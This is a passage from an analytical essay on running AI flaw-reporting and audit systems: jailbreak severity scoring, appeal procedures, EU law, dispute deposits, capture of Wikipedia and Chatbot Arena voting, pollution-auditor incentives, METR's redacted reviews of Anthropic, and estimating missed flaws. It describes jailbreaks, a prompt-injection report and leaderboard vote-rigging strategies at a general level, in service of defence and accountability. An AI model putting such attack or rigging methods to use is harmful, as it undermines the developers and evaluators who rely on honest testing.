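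Scores also change with time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak gains an attacker nothing. Using current scores makes sense for deciding what to fix now, but it would reward a developer for being slow. If scoring takes four months and rival models catch up in the meantime, a report that was serious when it arrived is scored as trivial. A record should therefore keep the score as of the day the report arrived and add a new one if circumstances change.

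The draft does not name anyone responsible for scoring or provide a way to dispute a score. Anthropic invites comments on the framework by email, which is useful for improving the rules but does not give a reporter a second decision on a report. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers usually listen to his organisation but contest severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI tests models for many of these developers before release, so a stranger with one good finding can probably expect a weaker response.

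Anyone with the evidence should be able to apply the scale, including the person who found the jailbreak. The developer's score should determine how fast its staff respond at first, because somebody has to decide that within hours. But the developer should give the reporter the four numbers, so that the reporter can dispute any of them. A government that relies on a score to restrict a model should have to do the same for the developer.

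Other bodies have continued this work. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the standard scores for software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common scale will make disputes clearer, but people will still need somewhere to take them.

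### What European law offers

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most developed rules for challenges, although they concern posts on online platforms rather than flaws in AI models. The rules have applied in full since February 2024, with exemptions for small companies.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 20 | A free internal complaint, open for at least six months after a decision; staff must supervise the outcome, and software alone may not decide it |
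| 21 | A certified outside body that normally decides within 90 days, but cannot bind the platform |
| 22 | Priority for notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national authority has approved |
| 23 | Suspension, after a warning, of people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices or complaints |

Article 20 covers people who reported a post as well as people whose post the platform removed. This is a good model for AI channels, where a wrong decision can harm either the person who reports a flaw or the company that built the system. The rules on cost are also worth copying. A user pays the outside body little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. A user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

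Platforms give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, though anyone can send one. An authority approves trusted flaggers for their expertise and their independence from platforms. If a platform finds that one has sent many inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it can pass the evidence to the authority, which may investigate and withdraw the status. An AI developer could give experienced testers similar priority while still letting newcomers submit reports without an invitation. Someone other than the developer should approve the testers, because the developer might withdraw the status from those who dispute its judgments.

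Under Article 23, platforms should consider the proportion of unfounded notices as well as their number. A cap based only on the number would treat someone with ten unfounded reports out of 200 the same as someone with ten out of 12, and would penalize the people who contribute most.

The AI Act addresses AI more directly but gives outsiders weaker rights. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the article does not guarantee the complainant a decision on the merits or an appeal. Article 89 lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the EU's AI Office about the model's developer. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. All three articles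 start to apply on 2 August 2026 and are not among the sections that the EU postponed that summer. People complaining about high-risk systems will still have few rules to cite until the main rules for those systems apply.

Article 94 of the Act also gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety. Before an authority imposes a measure, it must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it may act before hearing the company, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Under such a rule, the US government could still have suspended Fable on 12 June, but Anthropic would have had a much clearer way to challenge the suspension.

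### Putting money behind a dispute

Some systems try to discourage weak challenges by making the loser pay. This idea comes mostly from cryptocurrency, where strangers often have to settle disputes without a court.

In a smart-contract audit contest, independent auditors search a program that handles cryptocurrency for flaws, and judges divide the prize money. Sherlock, which runs such contests, gave auditors 48 hours to contest a judge's decision. In 2023, if a challenge failed, Sherlock deducted 10 USDC (about $10) from the auditor's next payout. Auditors didn't have to pay in advance, but this kind of penalty works only with people who expect to be paid again.

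A deposit discourages a challenge if the expected loss is greater than the expected gain. With a deposit of D and a gain of G from winning, a challenge is worth making if the chance of success is above D/(D + G). If an auditor could gain $500, a $10 deposit deters only an auditor who sees less than a 2% chance of winning. A deposit that small is enough to stop someone from contesting every decision out of habit, but not to make people check their arguments carefully.

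UMA's "optimistic oracle" uses larger sums. It supplies facts to programs that can't look them up, such as which side won a bet on the prediction market Polymarket. Someone proposes an answer and deposits a sum, typically $750. If nobody objects within about two hours, the answer stands. An objector must deposit the same amount, and if the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote on it. The winner gets their deposit back and half of the loser's.

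An objector with no other interest therefore risks $750 to win $375, which makes sense only with at least a two-thirds chance of success. But someone who will also lose a $10,000 bet unless the objection succeeds has reason to object with a chance of only 7%. The deposit therefore deters people with the most at stake the least. The token holders who vote on the objection may also have bets of their own.

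In August 2025 UMA changed the rules for Polymarket so that only approved proposers could submit answers. The first list had 37 addresses, some belonging to people with good records. Anyone could still object to an answer. HackerOne does roughly the reverse, since newcomers can submit a report to an open programme but cannot ask for mediation. UMA's arrangement is better when first answers are plentiful and a good record predicts accuracy, because an outsider can still correct an insider. It would be a bad way to collect reports of AI flaws, because the first person to notice a problem may have no record.

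The number of disputes would be a poor test of whether the change worked. It could fall because approved proposers make fewer mistakes, or because objectors see less chance of winning against them. UMA would need to compare how often the final answers were wrong before and after the change.

For AI safety reports, deposits on challenges, like fees for first submissions, seem worth trying only in paid programmes. It would be strange to ask someone to stake money on persuading a company that its product is unsafe. An operator can discourage repeated bad challenges in other ways.

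### A model appeal procedure

The following rules would suit a developer, a public database or an agency that judges reports of AI flaws.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Standing | The reporter, the developer, and anyone who loses access or faces a direct risk because of the decision; no minimum record |
| Evidence | Both sides see the report, the test results and every reason for the decision; readers can keep dangerous details confidential |
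| Deadline | 60 days to appeal and 14 days to decide; three days in an emergency |
| Second reader | Somebody who knows the subject and had no part in the first decision |
| Reasons | A written answer to each main argument, with the tests that the reader ran |
| Repeats | One appeal per decision unless there is new evidence |

The sixty-day deadline is shorter than the six months in the Digital Services Act because after six months the developer may have replaced the model, and nobody could repeat the test. The operator should keep a copy of the relevant version, or at least its logs, until the deadline passes.

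The second reader should study the report before reading the first decision, because it is hard to look at evidence afresh after reading why someone else dismissed it. Subject knowledge matters as much as independence, since two general triage staff who have never seen a prompt injection may make the same mistake. PromptArmor would have needed a reader who understood its attack, and a way to reach OpenAI if Bugcrowd still rejected the report.

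In the earlier example, a valid report is worth 40 hours of staff time. If a second reading takes four hours, hearing appeals is worthwhile when at least one in ten succeeds. At that rate, 50 appeals a year would take 200 hours and recover five valid reports. A much lower success rate is enough when a report may concern a severe flaw.

The right to appeal helps only people who use it. Suppose first readers wrongly close ten valid reports, half of the senders appeal, and second readers correct four of those five mistakes. Six valid reports stay closed. The message that closes a report should therefore link to the appeal form and list what evidence would change the decision.

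If the two sides still disagree about a finding that either rates CJS-3 or higher, an outside reader should decide, because a second employee is not neutral when the developer has a lot to lose from the answer. Both sides could choose the reader from a list agreed before any dispute, and the developer could pay a flat fee whatever the result. The decision should bind the developer on the severity score but not on how to repair the model, which the developer's engineers understand better.

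Emergency measures need a faster process. A government or developer could suspend a model at once but must then provide written evidence within 24 hours and hold a hearing within three days. The suspension would end after seven days unless an outside reader confirmed that the danger was still likely. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had the evidence by the evening of 13 June and a hearing by 15 June, the day its senior technical staff were already due to meet Commerce officials. The outside reader would have ruled by 19 June. Access might not have returned that day, because the government found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, but Anthropic would have known what it still had to fix.

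In an ordinary case, a tester might report on 1 March that a jailbreak makes a model find weaknesses in software. The first reader tries the jailbreak on a sample program and sees that a free model finds the same weaknesses. On 5 March the reader scores the jailbreak zero for capability gain, closes the report as CJS-0, and names the program and the free model in the written reasons.

The tester can see from these reasons that the sample was easy. On 12 March she appeals with a harder program, in which the jailbroken model found a weakness that the free model missed. A second reader runs both models five times on the new program. The jailbroken model finds the weakness four times, and the free model never finds it. On 24 March the second reader replaces the zero, scores the other three criteria and sends the results to the tester and the developer.

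The report ends up at CJS-2. In April the tester appeals again because she thinks it deserves CJS-3, but she sends no new evidence. The operator rejects the appeal in two sentences without running another test. If she did this repeatedly, the operator could warn her and then stop accepting her appeals for six months. It would still read her new reports, because someone who appeals too often may still find a serious flaw.

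## Keep developers, insiders and organised groups from controlling the process

An outside reader can settle a dispute fairly only if neither side controls the choice of reader. The same problem arises earlier, when someone decides who may examine a model. A developer can pick examiners who are likely to judge it leniently. People who have run a channel for years can admit their friends and keep out critics. Where a channel counts votes or reports, an organised group can outnumber everyone else.

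### How administrators took over the Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right accounts of history. Between 2017 and 2020, its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist wartime regime, called it a "collection and labor camp". When editors disagreed, the administrators reverted their edits and banned and blocked them.

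Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, asked why this happened on the Croatian edition but not on its sister editions, whose languages are close enough for readers of one to understand the others. They interviewed 15 people, including five from the Croatian edition, four from the Serbian one and five who work across many Wikipedias.

| Edition | Active editors (monthly average since 2016) | Devices used to read it (monthly average since 2016) |
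|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million |

The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were less attractive targets because both had fewer readers and the Serbo-Croatian one drew people tired of nationalist arguments. The Croatian and Serbian editions each offered a large audience and a national story to fight over, so comparing those two is the most informative.

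On Wikipedia, a "bureaucrat" can appoint and remove administrators, and a "checkuser" can see IP addresses and other technical data that help reveal when one person is using several accounts. The founders of the Croatian edition became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, the new group's leader was practically the only active bureaucrat, and newcomers could rise only through personal ties to the group. Another administrator then set up private channels on Discord and Telegram. According to one interviewee, he installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data to defend against accusations. The group agreed on its positions in private and presented them to other editors as a consensus.

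The same people therefore appointed the administrators, investigated abuse and settled disputes. Nobody on the Croatian edition could check them, and the editors who might have done so had left or could not get promoted.

In the Serbian edition's early days, by contrast, anybody who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and anybody who stayed for two months became a bureaucrat, according to one of its founders. An organised group could easily have waited two months, but the policy gave power to many different people before anyone tried to take over. A later group would have had to win over or remove most of them. Kharazian and colleagues also blame the Croatian editors' preference for personal, informal arrangements over formal rules.

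This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two main cases and on what people remembered years later. The founder who described the Serbian policy was describing their own success. The Serbian edition had more editors to resist a takeover, but the figures in the table start in 2016, when the Croatian group had been in control for at least five years, so some of the gap may be a result of the capture.

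Outside help came slowly. Wikimedia Foundation staff rarely intervene in how a single edition runs itself, and volunteers were largely responsible for getting many of the administrators removed by 2020. Editors could already complain on a central Wikimedia site that the Croatian group did not control, and the regional press had covered the problem. An independent place to complain was clearly useful, but someone also needs the authority and duty to act on complaints within weeks.

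A vetted testing programme could be captured in the same way if experienced testers both recommend new testers and advise on complaints. An operator should give these jobs to different people and publish how many newcomers apply and how many are admitted. Admitting everybody after a month would be a bad rule for a programme that tests for biological weapons risks, but an appeals panel could choose its members by lottery. Suppose an organised group makes up a fifth of the qualified candidates for seven seats. A random draw gives the group a majority about 3% of the time, and it would probably lose that majority at the next draw. If sitting members instead elect their successors, a group that wins four seats can keep them and take the other three.

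### A few hundred votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a popular website, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A high rank is good publicity, so developers and their supporters have a reason to cheat.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested attacks on a copy of Chatbot Arena's records, with about 1.7 million votes on 129 models, so that no fake votes reached the real ranking. The simplest attacker votes only when the favoured model appears, which would be in about one comparison in 65 if the site chose pairs evenly. A more effective attacker votes in every comparison, because a defeat for a close rival also helps the favoured model. A few hundred new votes cast this way were enough to raise a model's rank.

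*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates the number at roughly a thousand, also in a simulation, for a site without bot protection and other defences. Hiding the models' names does not prevent the attack, because an attacker can usually work out which model wrote an answer.

It may seem odd that so few votes matter among 1.7 million. The reason is that models near each other in the ranking are almost equally good. On the rating scale that the site uses, a model with a lead of d points over another should win a comparison with probability:

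P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 10-point rating lead over another should win 51.4% of their comparisons. Suppose a model has won half of 10,000 comparisons against opponents of equal strength. About 300 extra wins would raise its share to 51.4% and its rating by 10 points, which could move it past several close rivals.

Rankings this close can change without any cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which models ranked highest. It also cites a case in which careless voters were enough to shift the ranking. A site could reduce the reward for cheating by reporting closely ranked models as tied.

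Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. Its developers worked with the researchers behind the second simulation and were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. That study concludes that these defences make an attack substantially more expensive. The vote-rigging study also tested several defences, but it called for stronger ones.

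Both studies evaluate defences mainly by their effect on attackers, but logging in also takes honest voters time. If requiring a login cut honest votes by a third, as requiring accounts did to good edits on the wikis, the model in the example would have about 6,700 comparisons instead of 10,000. An attacker would then need only about 200 fake wins. To make up for the lost honest votes, the login would have to make each fake vote more than one and a half times as expensive. Requiring a separate phone number for every account could easily do that, but requiring a free email address would hardly slow down a script.

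For AI safety reports, the better remedy is to avoid deciding anything important by counting how many people or companies support a claim. A thousand people who repeat one claim about a chatbot have supplied one piece of evidence, and a competitor may have organised them. Likewise, when Amazon and at least five other companies contacted US officials about Fable 5, their calls were separate evidence only if each company had tested the bypass itself. Votes can still help decide which reports reviewers read first, provided that reviewers also pick some from the queue at random. An organised group could then delay a report it disliked but could not keep reviewers from reading it.

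### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on examiners chosen by the people they examine comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there must have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the customer.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system.

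| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Checks on the auditor | Little risk of a repeat measurement | Independent staff repeated some measurements, chosen at random |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors had not measured anything.

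Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. There is a good reason to think that the parts help each other. Suppose an auditor gains g from a false report, mostly through future business, and loses F if a repeat measurement exposes it. If the chance of a repeat is b, honesty pays when:

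bF > g

If pleasing the customer brings an auditor $200,000 in future business and one audit in five is repeated, the penalty must exceed $1 million. Few auditors could pay that. Assigning auditors at random makes pleasing the customer much less profitable. If it reduces the value of that future business to $20,000, a penalty just over $100,000 is enough.

Random assignment and central payment could carry over to AI with few changes. Repeat measurements would work for tests with a clear result, such as how often a known jailbreak succeeds. A second team could run the same prompts on the same version of the model, if the developer keeps a copy. Repeating the test would catch an auditor who invented results or never ran it.

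The method is weaker when auditors have to interpret evidence. A regulator can set a limit for soot, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about this danger are still too vague to verify or disprove. Two honest auditors could disagree about the same logs, so it would be wrong to fine one of them for it.

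Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants for what the auditors found. An honest audit of an AI company might change nothing if the company can ignore it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR, the research organisation that studied the attack on Hugging Face, is not paid by the developer, though the developer still chooses it. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and read internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no money.

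Two publications unfavourable to Anthropic followed on 5 November. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and compared this with what the company had told the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

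The disagreement about speed was partly over wording. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, available to METR, which gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it understated the acceleration by leaving readers to imagine a much lower figure, and only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out.

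METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, finding that its February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. So far, METR has been able to criticise the company without losing access.

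However, METR could show readers only part of its reasons. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

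That is a legitimate reason for redacting information if faster AI development is itself dangerous. But the same information is also commercially valuable, and readers cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

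The redactions make METR's conclusions harder for readers to check. METR's main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers gave 1.4. A sceptic could defend 1.4 from the public evidence but could not find out whether the redacted evidence rules it out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), also regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress. METR's conclusion that it saw no such bottleneck is one of the most alarming in the assessment, and readers mostly have to take it on trust.

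Even so, this was better than an earlier arrangement. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this, but readers can allow for a marked omission much more easily than for a sentence that someone may have softened.

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that the company could withdraw at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would often have to step aside.

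The November reviews are good evidence against the suspicion that METR would keep quiet to protect its friends. They do not answer the other two objections. Two and a half people cannot inspect everything at a company of Anthropic's size, and Anthropic could still end the arrangement. METR's funding gives it some protection. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could still pay its staff if Anthropic shut it out. A small consultancy that depended on audit fees might be less willing to criticise a client.

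### Choosing auditors for six companies

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its own external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

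This looks uncomfortably like the usual system in Gujarat, because the company being audited hires the auditor. Each company may also choose its auditor a month before its internal standards are due, so it can write the standards knowing who will check them.

*Random assignment* would be the most valuable change, since it stops companies from choosing their own auditors, the practice that corrupted audits in Gujarat. The six companies could agree on a pool of qualified teams and hold a public draw, leaving out any team with a financial or close personal tie to the company being audited. The government should not make the draw in private, because it has its own disputes with these companies, including the one over Fable 5. The main difficulty is that few teams can evaluate the most advanced models. If the pool contained only four teams, and two had ties to the company, the draw would be between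 just the other two. A company could therefore keep the auditor it has chosen and let the draw pick a second team to repeat part of the work.

*Separate funding* is cheap by these companies' standards. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to about 1,100 hours of work. At $100 an hour, the rate used in earlier examples, that is $110,000, or $660,000 for six similar audits. Specialists may cost five times as much, which would bring the total to $3.3 million. The companies could pay into a common fund that sets fees in advance and does not reduce them after a critical audit. METR's case shows that funding alone would not be enough, because an auditor that needs no money from the company still needs access. The contract should therefore guarantee access for a fixed period, say two years, whatever the auditor publishes.

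*Rotation* would stop the auditor and the company from getting too comfortable with each other. METR published at least nine reviews, tests or assessments of Anthropic's models and safety work between October 2025 and November 2026. That experience presumably helped it notice what the August report had left out, and a new team would need weeks to learn as much. The Gujarat experiment did not test rotation separately. Replacing half of the team each year would be a sensible compromise, because somebody would always know the company's systems. The people who leave should not choose their successors, or rotation could reproduce the Croatian problem.

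*Published rejections* would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Suppose a company's safeguards are poor, and each of five auditors independently has a 20% chance of missing this. If the company can ask all five for a preliminary opinion and hire whichever it likes best, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one that approves, and the public would see only the favourable audit. Each company should therefore disclose which auditors it approached, which it turned down or dismissed, and why. For individual testers, who may not want to be named, it could give the number of rejections for each reason.

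*Limits on confidentiality agreements* should start from the right METR obtained to disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The agreement should also list the permitted reasons for a redaction and forbid the company from editing conclusions. If the auditor thinks a redaction hides embarrassing rather than dangerous information, someone with no stake in the company should read the passage and decide. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should look at the full METR report, which would at least let someone outside the company judge whether the redactions were fair. But each additional reader is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive, but an auditor holding secrets from six companies would be a much more attractive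 target.

Cotra, who works at METR, gives another reason to publish as much evidence as possible. If auditors explain what they examined and how they analysed it, outside scientists can tell which auditors are competent, and companies will find it harder to hire overly friendly ones. She accepts that complete openness is impossible. Her argument is persuasive. METR's own November assessment shows how far even a willing evaluator can fall short of full openness when the company controls the redactions.

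*A second open channel* protects against auditors who miss problems or would prefer to ignore them. Employees should be able to write to the auditor without going through their managers, and outsiders should be able to send evidence about the audited models and contest a published audit. Someone other than the company and the auditor should keep a copy of each submission, just as Croatian editors needed a site that the administrators did not run. The channel would attract spam and perhaps organised campaigns by competitors, so reviewers should judge submissions on their evidence and ignore how many people send them.

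The companies can't build all of this by the end of December. They can hire auditors now on contracts that guarantee access and let the auditors disclose redactions, then set up the common fund and the draw during 2027. They should also agree on a date for publishing the first audits. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on time, never produce a completed audit and still keep its promise.

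## Check whether a restriction works and when to lift it

After imposing a restriction, the operator has to check whether it helped. The most obvious measure, the share of accepted reports that are valid, can rise even if the restriction stops many valid reports. It rises whenever the restriction stops a larger proportion of invalid reports than of valid ones.

Suppose a channel receives 400 reports a quarter and adopts the restriction from the earlier cost example, which lets through 70% of valid reports and 20% of invalid ones.

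| Per quarter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that reach a reviewer | 400 | 110 |
| Valid reports | 60 | 42 |
| Valid share | 15% | 38% |
| Review time, at three hours each | 1,200 hours | 330 hours |

The valid share has more than doubled, but the operator receives 18 fewer valid reports. The restriction may still be worthwhile, since it saves 870 hours, or about 48 for each valid report lost. But the operator can judge this only if it knows how many valid reports it lost.

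Figures per researcher can mislead too. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models a bounty in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Anti-spam rules make it harder for researchers to take part but don't affect attackers' ability to search. In the main example, the number of expert researchers falls from about 26 to nine. Those who remain have fewer rivals and search harder, so each one's chance of finding a flaw first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. But total search effort falls, and attackers win the race more often. Platform operators who tracked only the average researcher's success would think their rules were working. The model leaves out worthless reports, which are the reason for such rules, so it can't be used to judge whether real rules do more harm than good.

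Oyama and colleagues also propose a cautious test, under which a rule has helped if its savings exceed the cost of one successful attack multiplied by the fall in valid severe reports. With savings of $90,000 and three fewer valid severe reports, a rule passes if a successful attack would cost less than $30,000. The test assumes the worst case, in which attackers exploit every flaw that researchers no longer report, so passing is good evidence that a rule helped, but failing is only weak evidence that it didn't.

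### Recheck a random sample of rejections

Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to discard irrelevant documents before a trial. They call the share of discarded documents that are relevant *elusion*. They estimate it by reading a random sample of the discards, as the US court opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* explains.

A channel can audit its rejections in the same way. Suppose it rejected 2,000 submissions last year, and a second reader rechecks a random 300 and finds none valid. If 1% of all the rejections were valid, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, so up to 20 of the 2,000 rejected submissions could be valid. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for this calculation.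 If something has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper bound is 3/n.

The true number could also be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such an upper bound in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. An operator who entered 20 lost reports in the cost formula would probably exaggerate the harm.

At three hours each, 300 rechecks take 900 hours. A sample of 100 takes 300 hours, but if none of those is valid, there could still be up to 60 valid reports among the 2,000. An operator can spread the work out by rechecking six rejections a week, or about 300 a year.

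If the audit does find valid reports, the estimate is often imprecise. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, written for specialists in electronic evidence, describes a sample of 1,078 discarded documents, three of which were relevant. Based on that sample, the full set of discarded documents could contain from 60 to 810 relevant ones.

The operator should also decide in advance what to do when it finds a missed report. According to Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, the Rockford court found the sampling test reasonable and proportionate. Any relevant documents in the sample would go to the other side, which could use them to ask for a further search. A channel could likewise reopen the report, tell its sender, and recheck other submissions that reviewers closed for the same reason.

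As with appeals, the second reader should not see the first decision. Mixing in some accepted reports keeps that decision hidden and also checks whether those reports were valid. Including them also helps because, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a sample of discards alone can overstate how much of the relevant material a review has found.

An audit can still miss a valid report if both readers misunderstand it. It can also miss submissions that no reviewer saw. Apple's system blocked Bynario's report at the cap, so the report would appear in an audit only if the system had kept a copy.

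### Look for people who never submitted

An audit of rejections cannot include people who read the rules and gave up without submitting anything. The operator needs another source of information to find out what they would have reported.

US health inspectors have used a separate medical review to test hospitals' reporting systems. They checked whether hospitals had recorded 299 cases of harm among 770 patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*). HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals had missed about half, often because they defined harm narrowly.

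An earlier HHS OIG study estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only 14% of harm events. Another 61% were events that staff did not consider reportable, and the remaining 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but did not report this time. A clearer description of what to report might help with the 61%, and a shorter form might help with the 25%.

An AI developer could collect flaws in its models from public posts, customer support messages and the AI Incident Database, then count how many had also been submitted to its own reporting channel. If it finds 50 flaws within the channel's scope and 20 of them had been submitted, the channel captured 40%. A drop to 25% after a restriction would be a warning. This method misses flaws that nobody mentioned.

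Surveys can reach some of those people. The developer could ask a random sample of users whether they saw the model do something dangerous in the past month and, if so, whether they reported it. It could also ask former contributors why they stopped. Many won't reply, and those who do may have stronger opinions than the rest, so their reasons are more useful than the percentages.

### Estimate how many flaws remain

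Biologists use *capture-recapture* to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch a second group and see how many have marks. Software testers treat a flaw that two people find independently as a recapture.

Suppose an open group of testers finds 40 flaws in a model, a vetted group finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The vetted group found 12 of the open group's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 30 flaws imply a total of 100:

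N = (40 × 30)/12 = 100

Together the groups found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 of the estimated 100 flaws, so 42 remain unfound. Because both groups found only 12 of the same flaws, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 65 to 130 flaws in total.

Some of these results don't depend on the estimate. The open group found 28 flaws that the vetted group missed, so an operator relying on vetted testers alone would have missed them too. The vetted group found 18 that the open group missed, which is a reason to keep both.

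The formula assumes that the groups work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both groups tend to notice the easy flaws. The table shows how a model with 170 flaws could produce the same results.

| | Flaws | Open group finds | Vetted group finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Hard | 150 | 25 | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 170 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

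Most of the overlap comes from the easy flaws, which makes the two groups look more thorough than they are. In this case, 112 flaws remain unfound, not 42.

AI tools probably make the problem worse, because people who use similar tools find similar flaws. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, tells people to treat bugs found with AI as public, since several researchers often find the same one on the same day. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 2,457 bugs that software projects had later fixed. Other models had a 5% chance of finding a bug that one model missed in all nine of its runs, and an 87% chance of finding a bug that it found in all nine. If the searches had been independent, the two figures would have been about the same.

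An operator should therefore choose groups that use different methods. *HoF-Bench* (2026) found that different AI models miss partly different vulnerabilities, so using several models finds more than running one repeatedly. But if the groups look for entirely different things, such as flaws in medical advice and flaws in cybersecurity, they may find almost none in common. The formula will then give a total that is far too high, or no total at all if there is no overlap.

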